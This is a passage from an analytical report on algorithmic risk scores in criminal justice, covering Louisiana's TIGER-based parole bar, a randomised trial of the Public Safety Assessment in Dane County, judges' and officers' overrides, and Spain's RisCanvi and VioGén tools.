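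### Louisiana's bar on parole

Louisiana made the risk score a condition of parole, so the parole board cannot ignore it. The Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2*, the section of state law that governs the board, allows a panel to grant parole only by unanimous vote and only to a prisoner who meets five conditions. Four concern behaviour in prison: 36 months without a major disciplinary offence, 100 hours of pre-release classes where the prison offers them, any applicable substance abuse treatment, and a course in literacy, basic education or job skills (or a high school equivalency certificate). The fifth is a low-risk rating from a "validated risk assessment instrument" approved by the head of the corrections department.

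Under this section, the board cannot waive the fifth condition. The board must still consider all pertinent information about a prisoner, including conduct, training and medical reports, but none of this can make up for a moderate score.

These rules took effect on 1 August 2024, according to the official digest of the Louisiana Legislature's *Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024). A companion law abolished parole for nearly everyone who committed a crime after that date, so the score now matters mainly for people who were already in prison. Act 11 requires a low-risk rating before parole is granted, but its wording does not stop prisoners without one from applying. In practice, the state cancels their hearings. The parole board told reporters that it had cancelled at least 70 hearings between 1 August and 13 December 2024 because of the prisoner's score.

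The tool behind the rating is TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. ProPublica's *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a ‘moderate risk.’* (2025), an investigation with the New Orleans newsroom Verite News, traces it to a 2014 federal initiative to help states reduce their prison populations. The corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University built it with a $1.75 million federal grant. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, said it was meant to find the people at highest risk so that they could get the most counselling, therapy and job training. The parole board began to see the scores in 2018, as one of several pieces of information.

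The factors that ProPublica lists include the person's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations, none of which a prisoner can change. The tool does not count what someone has done in prison to reform, so classes, treatment and a clean record can satisfy the other four conditions without changing the score. About 13,000 people, nearly half of Louisiana's prisoners, had a moderate or high rating, though some would have been ineligible for parole anyway.

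Parole exists partly to reward change, which a fixed score cannot reflect. A tool that leaves out prison classes can still be accurate, since older facts such as age at first arrest may predict reoffending well. Stevenson, whom ProPublica interviewed, also objected that counting employment history makes poorer people less eligible for parole, and that counting drug convictions affects Black people more because drug laws are enforced unequally.

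### Two prisoners with the same rating

Calvin Alexander, the 70-year-old in ProPublica's title, is nearly blind and uses a wheelchair. He was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence on drug charges and had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. His daughter had prepared a room for him. Two months before his hearing in September 2024, prison officials wrote to say he was no longer eligible for parole because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. Decades earlier he had broken the terms of his parole by drinking and staying out after curfew, and parole violations count heavily in the score.

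Alonzo Allen had the same rating and a similar record when he went before the board in 2021. He was serving 40 years for drug offences and for carrying a gun, and his parole had been revoked twice. His warden told the board that he had worked hard on his addiction and had kept taking classes after they could no longer shorten his sentence. One board member, Alvin Roche' Jr., asked whether the instrument might be wrong about Allen. The board voted unanimously to release him, and nearly four years later he was working full time as a truck driver and had not violated his parole.

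Allen's success is consistent with his TIGER score, because many people in a moderate-risk group will not reoffend, and he may be one of them. But the two cases show the kind of evidence that a board can use and a formula like TIGER cannot. Alexander's disability is not among the inputs ProPublica reports, but it obviously bears on how likely he is to return to selling drugs. Under the earlier rules, a board member could have pointed this out.

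Even before the law required it, some board members refused to parole anyone with a moderate or high score, former members told ProPublica. Tony Marabella, a former judge on the board, gave more weight to a prisoner's discipline and progress. A moderate-risk prisoner's chances therefore depended partly on which members sat on the panel. The 2024 law removed that inconsistency, but it also meant that Allen and Alexander were treated alike and both refused.

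The board can use its remaining discretion only to deny release. It can refuse any low-risk prisoner, and a single member's vote is enough. Act 11 also lets it withdraw a grant of parole at any time before release, for any reason it considers appropriate. In July 2025, board member Steve Prator's vote alone denied parole to Tyrone Charles, who had served three decades for an armed robbery that Prator's own detectives had investigated. Louisiana's legislators evidently trusted board members to spot danger that the tool had missed, but not to recognize when it had wrongly marked a prisoner as dangerous.

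### The state's reasons and the fall in parole

State Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, said it would make the system more efficient by removing hopeless petitions so that the board could focus on the most deserving prisoners. ProPublica found that the number of cases the board heard had already fallen by 40 per cent between 2016 and 2023. That drop does not suggest a growing load of hearings, though the board could still have had a backlog of applications.

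Governor Jeff Landry gave a different reason. He called the existing system a revolving door and an insult to victims, and said post-conviction programmes returned unreformed criminals to the streets. His argument has little support in the state's own figures. In the corrections department's 2023 annual report, the five-year reoffending rate was 22.2 per cent for people released on parole and 40.3 per cent for people released at the end of their sentences. Parole may not have caused the difference, since a competent board will choose safer people to release. But if so, the board was choosing reasonably well before the law restricted its choice.

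Parole has since fallen steeply. Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* (2026) compares Landry's first two years in office with the two years before them:

| | Two years before Landry | Landry's first two years |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| People paroled | 858 | 185 |
| Share of hearings that led to parole | 48% | 26% |

If the board had kept granting parole at 48 per cent, 714 hearings would have led to about 343 releases instead of 185. Most of the drop in releases came from fewer hearings, and the rest from a stricter board. But TIGER cannot explain the whole decline in hearings. The law was in force for only about 17 of Landry's 24 months, and it also lengthened the required period of good conduct from one year to three. Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, told ProPublica that a 2017 reform had temporarily enlarged the pool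 of eligible prisoners, which had since shrunk. The 70 cancelled hearings are the clearest direct count of the score's effect, but they cover only the first four and a half months.

A year in a Louisiana state prison costs about $37,000 per person, against $2,200 for parole supervision. The Crime and Justice Institute, a research organisation, predicts that the whole rollback of parole will double the prison population by 2034 and require about $2 billion in new prisons (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026, *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More*). Most of that would come from abolishing parole for new prisoners. Still, it is hard to call a rule efficient when it saves the cost of a hearing but adds years of spending on custody.

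### Court challenges and amendments

The US Constitution forbids laws that increase a punishment after the crime. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told ProPublica that Louisiana's rule appears to do this, because the chance of parole has traditionally been part of the sentence and a prisoner can do nothing to lower the score. Her argument is strongest for people like Alexander, who were sentenced when a moderate rating did not bar them from parole. No court appears to have ruled on it.

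The Louisiana Legislature has amended its parole laws several times since 2024 but has kept the general requirement. *Act 158 (HB 208)* (2025) created a separate route for prisoners facing deportation. They need the approval of the governor and the district attorney, but the conditions listed in the official digest do not include a low-risk score. *Act 425 (HB 280)* (2026) tidied the rules for people who committed their crimes as juveniles and kept the low-risk rating among their conditions. *House Bill No. 245* (2026) amended the parole board's statute only on notices before medical parole hearings.

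Louisiana law also provides for less restrictive uses of risk scores. The Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.21* provides for a pilot programme in which risk scores inform parole decisions to make them more objective and consistent. The statute that now bars moderate-risk prisoners from parole still includes an old instruction to the corrections department to plan for a tool that would be available to the board "for consideration and use". A low-risk condition in almost identical words appears in Justia's *2011 Louisiana Laws* (2011), but it became a condition of parole generally only in 2024.

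### What a binding score removes

When a legislature makes a risk score advisory, little may change. Kentucky's judges went back to their habits, and Virginia's used the score when it fit their own view of a just sentence. Making the score binding solves this problem, but Keith Jones, a former member of Louisiana's parole board, objected, "Why have a parole board?" A binding score takes the decision away from the only official who meets the prisoner and could notice that the rating is wrong.

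Whether a score binds officials to release people or to hold them matters as much as how tightly it binds. Under Kentucky's 2017 rule, a wrong rating can free someone who then misses court or commits an offence. The courts and police will often record these failures, so officials can count them and change the rule. Under Louisiana's rule, a wrong rating keeps a harmless person in prison, where he has no chance to prove he is harmless. He will usually get out at the end of his sentence, but by then he is years older, and his good behaviour is weak evidence of whether he could have gone home earlier. Because its mistakes are harder to detect, the Louisiana rule needs more outside checking than Kentucky's, but its text provides for none.

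Louisiana could take a middle course by keeping its presumption against moderate-risk prisoners but letting a unanimous panel set it aside with written reasons. The law already requires a unanimous vote for every grant, so one doubtful member could still block a release. Scholars who want to restrict overrides would object that this lets the board rely on intuition again. The written reasons would at least allow an auditor to compare the exceptions with later outcomes and find out whether the board or the tool had been more accurate.

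### How states choose and test their tools

A binding rule also gives great power to whoever selects the tool. Louisiana's statute leaves that choice to the head of the corrections department and does not name TIGER. The tool must be "validated", but the section does not specify who must test it, on which prisoners or how recently. It also sets no maximum rate of wrong flags and does not define low risk. A new tool or a different cut-off could open or close parole to thousands of people without a vote in the legislature.

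Bavitz and colleagues observe that legislators usually decide to adopt risk assessment and leave the choice of tool to officials, few of whom know much about statistics. Sometimes an expert sentencing commission chooses the tool, as in Virginia, but more often general purchasing staff do.

Wisconsin had even less direction from its legislature before Loomis. In 2006, judges and other court officials began a pilot to find low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. Each of the eight participating counties chose its own tool. Several picked the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, while La Crosse County, where Loomis was later sentenced, picked COMPAS. The presentence reports followed a standard format, but their scores came from different formulas. In 2009 the legislature required risk tools, but only for allocating services after conviction. No statute limited how a sentencing judge could use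 a score, so the state supreme court had to set the limits itself.

Bavitz and colleagues want buyers to ask how accurately the tool predicts, whether it treats groups fairly, whether judges and defendants can understand it, and whether staff can operate it properly. They also want training, consultation with the communities most affected, and regular re-evaluation after the purchase. They consider openness necessary but not enough, because a fully public formula can still produce unjust results. Alexander, who did not have even that openness, told reporters that prisoners had no idea how the scores worked.

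A tool's purpose also belongs on the buyer's list. COMPAS and TIGER were both meant to help correctional staff manage and treat people, and both ended up affecting how long people stayed in prison. When TIGER was used to assign counselling, someone wrongly rated moderate risk took classes he did not need. The same rating can now keep him in prison for years longer, but the 2024 law did not require the department to reconsider the cut-off.

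## The Dane County trial: what happened when judges were given scores at random

The before-and-after studies of Kentucky and Virginia could not fully separate the effect of the score from other changes in the courts. To isolate that effect, researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave the court a risk score in about half of its cases, chosen in effect at random. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) wrote that they knew of no earlier randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect real judges' decisions. The score barely changed how many people the court released without payment, and the researchers could not detect any change in how often the court was wrong.

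### From nine factors to a recommendation

The county used the Public Safety Assessment, which the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures developed with researchers. The formula uses nine factors. One is age, and the other eight concern the charge or the criminal record: whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, previous misdemeanour convictions, previous felony convictions, previous violent convictions, any previous sentence to incarceration, missed court dates in the past two years, and missed court dates before then. It does not use race or gender.

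Court staff find these facts in online records and add up the points. The scores for missing court and for a new crime run from one to six, and the score for a new violent crime is a yes-or-no flag. The local framework then combines the three scores with other information, such as the type of charge. In Dane County, its recommendations ranged from a signature bond, which releases a person on a signed promise to return, to cash bail with the strictest conditions. The framework also reflects local resources and tolerance for risk, so two counties could give the same person identical scores and opposite recommendations.

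The official at the first hearing is a court commissioner, whom the researchers call the judge. In cases with a score, the judge got a printout of the three results, the recommendation, and the age and criminal history used to produce them. The prosecution and defence got it too, according to the Dane County Criminal Justice Council's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre trial initial appearance* (2019). In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the defence lawyer sometimes described the defendant's job, family and time in the area.

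### Even and odd case numbers

A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. Staff calculated a score for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. Only the clerk knew which number was coming next, so prosecutors could not time a charge to get a score or avoid one.

The trial began on 11 April 2017 (Greiner and Griffin, 2018, *Dane County PSA RCT Update*) and ran until the end of 2019. The published analyses cover 1,891 cases from the first 12 months, one for each person arrested, with a year of follow-up. The researchers refer to "the judge" in the singular, and *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) states that the same judge decided cases in both groups, so the results may reflect the habits of very few people.

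| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge gave a signature bond | 705 (75%) | 705 (74%) |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 238 (25%) | 243 (26%) |
| Tool recommended cash bail | 344 (36%) | 335 (35%) |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Tool recommended cash bail, judge gave a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Tool recommended a signature bond, judge imposed cash bail | 89 | 70 |

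The judge gave exactly 705 signature bonds in each group. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time, but in these data the judge's decisions matched the recommendations at that rate when the judge had not seen them. Decisions and recommendations will often match because both start from the same criminal record. The effect of the printout was the difference between the match rates with and without it, about 5.6 percentage points.

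### Counting errors that the records do not show

Ben-Michael and colleagues define a false negative as a judge giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime, and a false positive as a judge imposing cash bail on someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. Court records show only the false negatives, since nobody sees how a person given cash bail would have behaved without it.

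The trial cannot reveal the number of false positives either, but it can reveal how much the score changed that number. Taking new crimes as the outcome, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. Because staff gave out the printouts at random, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond.
2. Each of these people got either a signature bond, which was correct, or cash bail, which was a false positive.
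3. The records show how many people got a signature bond and committed no new crime. If that share is one percentage point higher in the group with scores, the share of false positives must be one point lower.

The counts that Imai and colleagues published allow a rough version of this calculation. Without the score, 494 of 943 people (52.4 per cent) got a signature bond and had no new crime on record. With it, 503 of 948 (53.1 per cent) did, so false positives fell by about 0.7 percentage points. False negatives fell from 22.4 to 21.3 per cent. Together, that is 1.7 fewer errors per 100 cases, but the margin of error on these raw counts is about seven errors per 100 cases either way, so chance could easily explain the difference.

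Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for the characteristics of the people arrested, which should make their estimates more precise. They found no significant change in errors for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes, overall or among white people, non-white people, men or women. The result makes a large improvement unlikely but does not rule out a small one. The findings on missed court dates deserve some extra caution, because Imai and colleagues report that just under 30 per cent of people missed court, while Ben-Michael and colleagues, using a slightly updated version of the data, report 18 per cent.

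### The tool on its own

The tool never decided a case alone in the trial, but staff had calculated its recommendation for every case, so the researchers could compare the judge's decisions with what would have happened if the judge had always followed the tool's recommendation. Where the two agreed, their errors were the same and cancel out in the comparison. In the 195 cases without a printout where the tool recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, the records show how people behaved, and so whether cash bail would have been unnecessary. The records can't show this for the 89 cases where the judge imposed cash bail and the tool would not have. For those, the researchers worked out the best and worst possible results for the tool, so the comparison gives a range.

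Even at the favourable end of that range, the tool alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge. The pattern was strongest for non-white people. The tool generally did no better at identifying people who would miss court or reoffend, and its total error rate was higher for new violent crimes. The researchers ran the same test on Llama 3, an open language model, and it was also harsher than the judge when given the tool's inputs and asked for a decision.

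How much this counts against the tool depends on how bad a false positive is, which is the same policy choice that arises in setting a cut-off. For new violent crimes, the judge clearly did better than the tool if needless cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a missed violent crime. If the missed crime is more than about three times as bad as needless bail, the trial gives no clear answer. For missed court dates, the judge clearly did better only if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as the missed date. The researchers tried weights from 0.01 to 100, and the tool never clearly did better than the judge.

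Part of the fault may lie with the county's framework, which turned the scores into recommendations of cash bail. A more lenient framework could have used the same scores and recommended cash bail less often. That probably would not have solved everything, because Imai and colleagues found the recommendations only mildly informative. They estimated that the share of people who needed cash bail was only slightly higher among those for whom the tool recommended it than among the rest.

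They also found what they call suggestive evidence that the printout made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards higher-risk men. It therefore seemed to widen an existing gap between the sexes, though the formula does not use gender. The printout had no clear effect on racial differences among men.

### What one county cannot show

These results come from interim data covering about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial. They concern one tool, one county's framework and a choice between two kinds of bail. Cash bail does not always lead to detention, because some people pay and go home. The analysis leaves out other conditions, such as drug testing. The judge saw printouts in every second case and might have learned to guess the score in the others, which would make the tool look less influential than it is. The researchers checked whether one case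 affected the next and found no sign that it did.

Dane County deserves credit for allowing the trial, but it did not wait for the results before making the scores available at first hearings for everyone in custody, starting on 3 January 2020. The final report, Danser, Greiner and colleagues' *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024), came four years later. The county's justice council had promised to review the framework and study racial equity during 2020, but a review is easier to act on before a tool becomes routine.

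An average can also hide differences between judges. If the score helps one judge and misleads another, a trial may show no overall effect, and a trial with very few judges cannot separate the two effects.

### Good and bad overrides

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang examined those differences in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), a study of bail decisions by 62 judges in a large American jurisdiction. The court assigned cases at random, so each judge received a similar mix of defendants, and the economists could compare judges who overrode the algorithm with one another and with the algorithm. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study found that some judges made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it, while others made worse ones.

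To find out why, the economists collected details the algorithm did not use from case reports, such as homelessness, an out-of-state address, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's advice. They then trained a model to predict each judge's decisions. Adding these details improved its predictions for the better judges but worsened them for the weaker ones, which suggests that the better judges used this information more consistently. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. Weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this was a poor predictor of whether someone would break the terms of release. With only 62 judges, the evidence on how the two groups differ is suggestive.

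The study partly supports both sides of the dispute over overrides, because banning them would prevent the weaker judges' mistakes but also the better judges' corrections.

An oversight body cannot judge the quality of overrides by counting them. Suppose two judges each depart from the tool in 30 of every 100 cases, one because of aggravating details and the other because of out-of-state addresses. Their override rates are the same, but only the first judge is improving on the tool. A low rate is no more informative, because the Dane County judge agreed with the tool in 70 per cent of cases without seeing it.

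To tell the two judges apart, an oversight body needs each case's recommendation, decision, reason and later outcome, grouped by judge. Outcomes can confirm or refute only the lenient overrides, so the body has to assess the strict ones by comparing judges who received similar cases. It can do that with confidence only where the court assigns cases at random.

### The staff who shape the score first

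All of these comparisons take the score as given. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, studied the people who produce it. She interviewed 26 supervisors and data analysts in 11 states and 48 people in Virginia, for a total of 74. The Virginia group was mostly pretrial officers and their supervisors but also included 16 public defenders. She also visited eight jurisdictions, where she shadowed officers and watched bail hearings.

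Virginia's pretrial tool, which is separate from its sentencing tool, relies partly on an interview in jail, which doesn't always happen. Pretrial officers suspected that jail staff falsely reported that defendants had refused interviews to avoid having to arrange them. A public defender told Riley that courts hold a missing interview against the defendant. A defendant can therefore look uncooperative because of a false report by jail staff.

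Officers also interpret the questions differently. One told Riley that a person counts as employed if they work 20 hours a week, while a colleague in the same office required 30 and excluded odd jobs. The manual lists past drug treatment as a sign of drug abuse without defining how far back "the past" goes. When a defendant was close to the line between release and detention, one officer deliberately went back to the answers on work and drugs to see whether changing them would alter the recommendation, and sometimes kept the change.

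Virginia lets officers formally override the tool by recommending something different and explaining why in a short paragraph, but state guidelines say they should not do this in more than 15 per cent of cases. Officers can get around the limit by leaving the recommendation alone and describing aggravating or mitigating circumstances to the judge in writing. The limit controls only the number of recorded overrides, and an officer who changes an answer on the form will appear to agree with the tool completely.

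The officers' reasons often differed from those in the rules. Several thought that people addicted to drugs were safer in jail than at home, though the tool predicts missed court dates and new arrests, not overdoses. Others recommended detention for people accused of rape or child sexual abuse because they feared blame if something went wrong. One preferred to override the computer and "let the judge override me". A judge may mistake such a recommendation for an assessment of the defendant's risk when it partly reflects the officer's own risk of being blamed.

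The Public Safety Assessment avoids some of this because it needs no interview, but someone still has to decide which offences count as violent. A manager in one state told Riley that counties entered the data in whatever way made most sense to them. Kentucky calculates the scores in state-run call centres, which makes training and checking easier, but officers there still write investigative reports for judges and can use them to argue for or against the recommendation.

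Riley sorts these practices by whether rules govern them, whether they leave a trace, who can see them and whether they break a rule. An oversight body that compares judges' decisions with the final recommendation will catch only the formal practices. To find the rest, it would have to rescore a sample of cases from the original records. The Dane County researchers did at least review quality reports on the staff who entered the data. Riley points out that more checking leaves officers less freedom to use their judgement in unusual cases. Her interviews cannot show how often staff alter a score, and she recruited many of her interviewees outside Virginia from places with grants to reduce their jail populations.

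### How far the evidence reaches

The Dane County judge did better than the tool, but this does not mean that judges generally predict better than algorithms. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained a more complex model on bail cases. In simulations, following the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent, or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent. The judges in that study released people with a predicted risk of 75 per cent nearly as often as people with a predicted risk of 48 per cent. Among high-risk people, they were most likely to release those whose current charge was minor. In Dane County, however, the printout changed the judge's decisions only slightly.

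Their review finds the same gap between prediction and practice in other studies. It cites a meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues (2019) of 22 observational studies, in which the use of risk tools was associated with small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, though more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In a laboratory experiment by Green and Chen (2019), people who saw a score predicted more accurately than people who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm. These results fit the review's overall conclusion that risk tools have modest effects and that there is little over-reliance on them.

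That conclusion is reasonable for American judges, the subject of most of the good studies, but the review is a weak basis for extending it to other people. The review was not systematic. It relied on targeted searches, citation tracking and its authors' existing knowledge, and covered mostly English-language work from 2010 to 2025, so it may have missed studies that point the other way. Research on automation bias also suggests that workload affects how far people rely on a computer's advice. In Dane County, the judge decided after hearing from lawyers who had the same printout and could dispute it. A police officer or prison psychologist who fills in a risk form alone does not hear such arguments, and may respond to the score differently.

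## RisCanvi and VioGén: how often officials in Spain change the score

Catalonia uses RisCanvi to estimate the risk that prisoners will reoffend. Police in Spain use VioGén to estimate whether a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. Unlike the Dane County judge, who received a finished score from court staff, the prison psychologists and police officers who use these tools fill in the risk forms themselves. They or their colleagues then decide whether to accept the result, and officials report that they accept it about 95 per cent of the time.

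### How Catalan prisons use RisCanvi

Catalonia introduced RisCanvi in 2009. Psychologists, criminologists, social workers and educators interview each prisoner, in principle every six months, and enter their findings into the tool. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* describes a ten-item version for general screening and a 43-item version for violent offenders, people with a high screening result and anyone else staff choose. RisCanvi assesses the risk of reoffending in general, violent reoffending, self-harm, violence inside prison and breaking the terms of temporary leave.

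*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, by Ashwin Singh and Carlos Castillo, counts 20 RisCanvi items that a prisoner cannot change and 23 that can change over time, such as education. A Catalan prisoner may therefore be able to lower his score, unlike a Louisiana prisoner rated by TIGER. RisCanvi's formula does not guarantee this, and Singh and Castillo had to add that guarantee to the replacement models they tested.

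RisCanvi rates people as low, medium or high risk. About 100 of its 750 daily users act as "validators", who compare the result with the information their colleagues entered and decide the final level, so the psychologist who met the prisoner does not necessarily make the final decision. About eleven years after the tool was introduced, Jordi Camps, who headed the justice department's rehabilitation service, told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' level matched the algorithm's in "95% of cases, if not more". This figure does not separate stricter changes from more lenient ones.

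Prison staff use the RisCanvi result when they consider temporary leave, transfers, a change of prison regime or parole, and judges then consider the staff's evaluation. It is unclear who is responsible for the score. Camps said the professionals decide. The director of the research group that developed RisCanvi said a judge decides in the end, according to Tweakers' *Algoritme dat Catalaanse gevangenen beoordeelt werkt deels willekeurig*. Judges treat the decision as the prison administration's, which makes it very difficult for a prisoner to appeal against the score itself.

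### RisCanvi's errors and its two audits

An official study from 2014 found that RisCanvi had rated 77 per cent of the prisoners who reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57 per cent of those who did not as low risk. Because few people reoffended, more than four in five of the prisoners rated medium or high risk did not reoffend. The prison department later adjusted the cut-offs to reduce these false alarms.

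The tool now seems to err the other way. Singh and Castillo tested it on 1,881 people released in 2019, counting anyone who returned to prison for a new crime within five years. RisCanvi wrongly flagged only 5 per cent of the people who stayed out of prison but missed 84 per cent of those who returned. It classified 71.5 per cent of people correctly, compared with 71 per cent for a tool that flagged nobody. The two studies used different versions of RisCanvi and different outcomes, so the new cut-offs may explain only part of the change. Whatever the cause, staff who rely on a low rating will miss most of the people who go on to reoffend.

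Camps confirmed that nobody outside the administration had audited RisCanvi in its first eleven years. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, later tried to reconstruct the tool from the outside. Its report, *Automating (In)Justice*, concluded that similar prisoners sometimes received very different ratings for no visible reason. Tweakers noted that nobody could tell how closely the reconstruction matched the real system, and that the authorities had not yet replied. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, one of RisCanvi's creators, told Euronews (2024) that Eticas had used data from 2015 and that the algorithm had changed substantially since then.

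The data company Dribia had much better access, because it received the justice department's (Departament de Justícia) own data for 2015 to 2020. The department published the full 87-page audit, *Auditoria de l'algorisme RisCanvi*, in 2024. According to Euronews, Dribia found no "serious discriminatory biases" by age, gender or nationality. Singh and Castillo cite the same audit as finding a high rate of missed reoffenders and significantly different false positive rates for Spaniards and foreigners. Both accounts can be accurate if Dribia did not regard that gap as serious. A prison department psychologist told AlgorithmWatch that RisCanvi uses different cut-offs depending on nationality, gender and age, so part of any gap reflects a choice by whoever set the cut-offs.

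Dribia recommended replacing the formula with a machine-learning model. Singh and Castillo found that a simple points system predicted just as well and treated groups more evenly. The Catalan government planned to update the algorithm in 2025, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025), but Singh and Castillo's 2026 paper still treats the older type of model as current.

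Officials must assess prisoners on time for RisCanvi to help, however good its formula is. Ara reports that 7,302 prisoners were involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022, and 79 per cent of them had no valid RisCanvi rating at the time. Some had never been rated, and others had ratings that had expired after six months. Catalan News' *Mas d'Enric prison broke recidivism protocol for inmate who killed staff member* describes a prisoner who lost his kitchen job after a fight, returned to it in January 2024 and killed a member of the kitchen staff that March. A first act of aggression is supposed to trigger a new assessment. Without one, prison officials had no new score to accept or override, though nobody can know whether it would have kept him out of the kitchen.

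### How VioGén sets police protection

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007, and police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. When a woman reports violence, an officer marks 35 risk indicators as present or absent, using her answers and other evidence. The indicators include the use of a weapon, threats that have escalated in the past six months, and the man's jealousy or suicidal behaviour. The program adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level. Although the formula is simple, it is likely to count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026).

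Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) gives the five levels then in use:

| Level | Share of active cases, 2021 | Police reassess within |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 45.3% | No interval listed |
| Low | 41.8% | 60 days |
| Medium | 12.0% | 30 days |
| High | 0.8% | 7 days |
| Extreme | 0.02% | 72 hours |

Women at the two lowest levels get little more than follow-up calls and occasional checks. From the medium level up, police add protection such as patrols near the woman's home and monitoring of the man's movements. At the extreme level they guard her around the clock, but only about 14 cases, or 0.02 per cent of the 2021 caseload, were at that level.

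The developers set the cut-offs for an earlier version of VioGén to miss few women in danger, put most serious cases above medium, and keep the number of cases at each level in line with police resources. A woman's level therefore partly reflects how many women the police can protect. The cut-offs are fixed numbers, though, so a budget cut would not change anyone's level until someone reset them. Eticas therefore goes a little too far in concluding that VioGén gives only as many extreme scores as the state can afford. But a woman with a low level has no way of knowing that police staffing influenced the cut-offs.

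Under the rules Eticas described, officers could raise the VioGén risk level but not lower it. A 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, which Eticas cites, found that they kept the automatic level in 95 per cent of cases. Officials gave the same figure ten years later in *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation published by The Star. The questionnaire changed several times in between, so either officers' behaviour stayed much the same or officials were repeating the old figure.

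### When the level was too low

Lobna Hemid went to the police near Madrid in January 2022 after her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. During the interview, she was tired and wanted to go home. VioGén rated her risk as low, and the officers accepted the rating. Her neighbours, who had heard her screams, said police never interviewed them. She obtained a restraining order, which her husband largely ignored. When her brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help, the lawyer replied that the police would do nothing because the score was low. Her husband killed her seven weeks after her first report.

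A judge can correct a low VioGén rating but may instead rely on it. In 2016 a judge near Seville refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her negligible VioGén score and her husband's clean record. Her husband killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a verdict against the state for failing to assess the danger properly and to protect her.

The Star reports that partners or former partners have killed at least 247 women after a VioGén assessment. The ministry would not disclose those women's risk levels, but judicial reports gave them for 98 women, of whom 55 had been rated negligible or low. The levels may still be useful. About 83 per cent of active cases were at those two levels in 2024, so women rated medium or higher were roughly a sixth of the caseload but 44 per cent of the 98 deaths, despite getting more protection. The ministry objected that some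 of the women were killed more than a year after their first assessment or by a different partner.

Killings are very hard to predict because they are rare. In 2019 the ministry added a separate scale for the risk of homicide. Its developers report that it flags 84 per cent of women who are later killed and correctly clears 60 per cent of the rest, and that 19 per cent of flagged cases end in homicide. The 19 per cent figure depends on how common killings were in their sample. By the ministry's count, about 0.03 per cent of women who report violence are later killed. At that rate, the scale would flag about 40 per cent of the women who report, and only about one in 1,600 of those flagged would be killed. The police could not guard all of them, so someone still has to choose which women to guard.

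### What Eticas could learn without the data

Eticas asked the ministry for information about VioGén in 2018 and got a meeting only after a member of Congress helped. The group offered a free, confidential audit, but the ministry never accepted the offer or released the dataset. Eticas then worked with the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of women who have survived domestic violence, to interview 31 women who had been through the system and survey seven lawyers.

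More than 80 per cent of the women described problems with the questionnaire. Many had answered it straight after an attack, and one had an anxiety attack and went to hospital. About a third never learned their risk level. The sample came from one support network, so we can't tell from it how common these problems are across Spain. But the women's accounts show how a formula can receive bad information even when every officer follows the procedure.

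The statistical part of Eticas's work is weaker. Eticas examined court records of 126 women who had reported a man before he killed them, and found that 71 had received no protection order. It counted these as VioGén's mistakes and concluded that VioGén systematically gave lower scores to women without children. But the records contained protection orders, which judges grant, and no VioGén scores. Only 21 of the women had no children, so the difference between them and the mothers could also be due to chance. Eticas acknowledged that settling the question required the original database, which only the ministry could provide.

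The ministry calls it an "incontestable fact" that VioGén has reduced violence, and says that repeat attacks have fallen from 40 to 15 per cent of cases since 2007. Other changes in those years may also have contributed to the fall, and it would be unethical to deny some women an assessment to create a comparison group. Most published studies of VioGén's accuracy are by people who built it or work for the ministry or the police.

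### Changes since 2025

The government announced an overhaul, VioGén 2, in January 2025 after officials faced questions about the system's effectiveness, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). A year later, the officials in charge told El País that the new system was faster and open to more institutions (*El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo*, 2026). Police can now open a case without a complaint from the victim, and 25 to 30 per cent of new cases start this way. This matters because in 73 per cent of the killings that Eticas studied, the woman had never reported the man.

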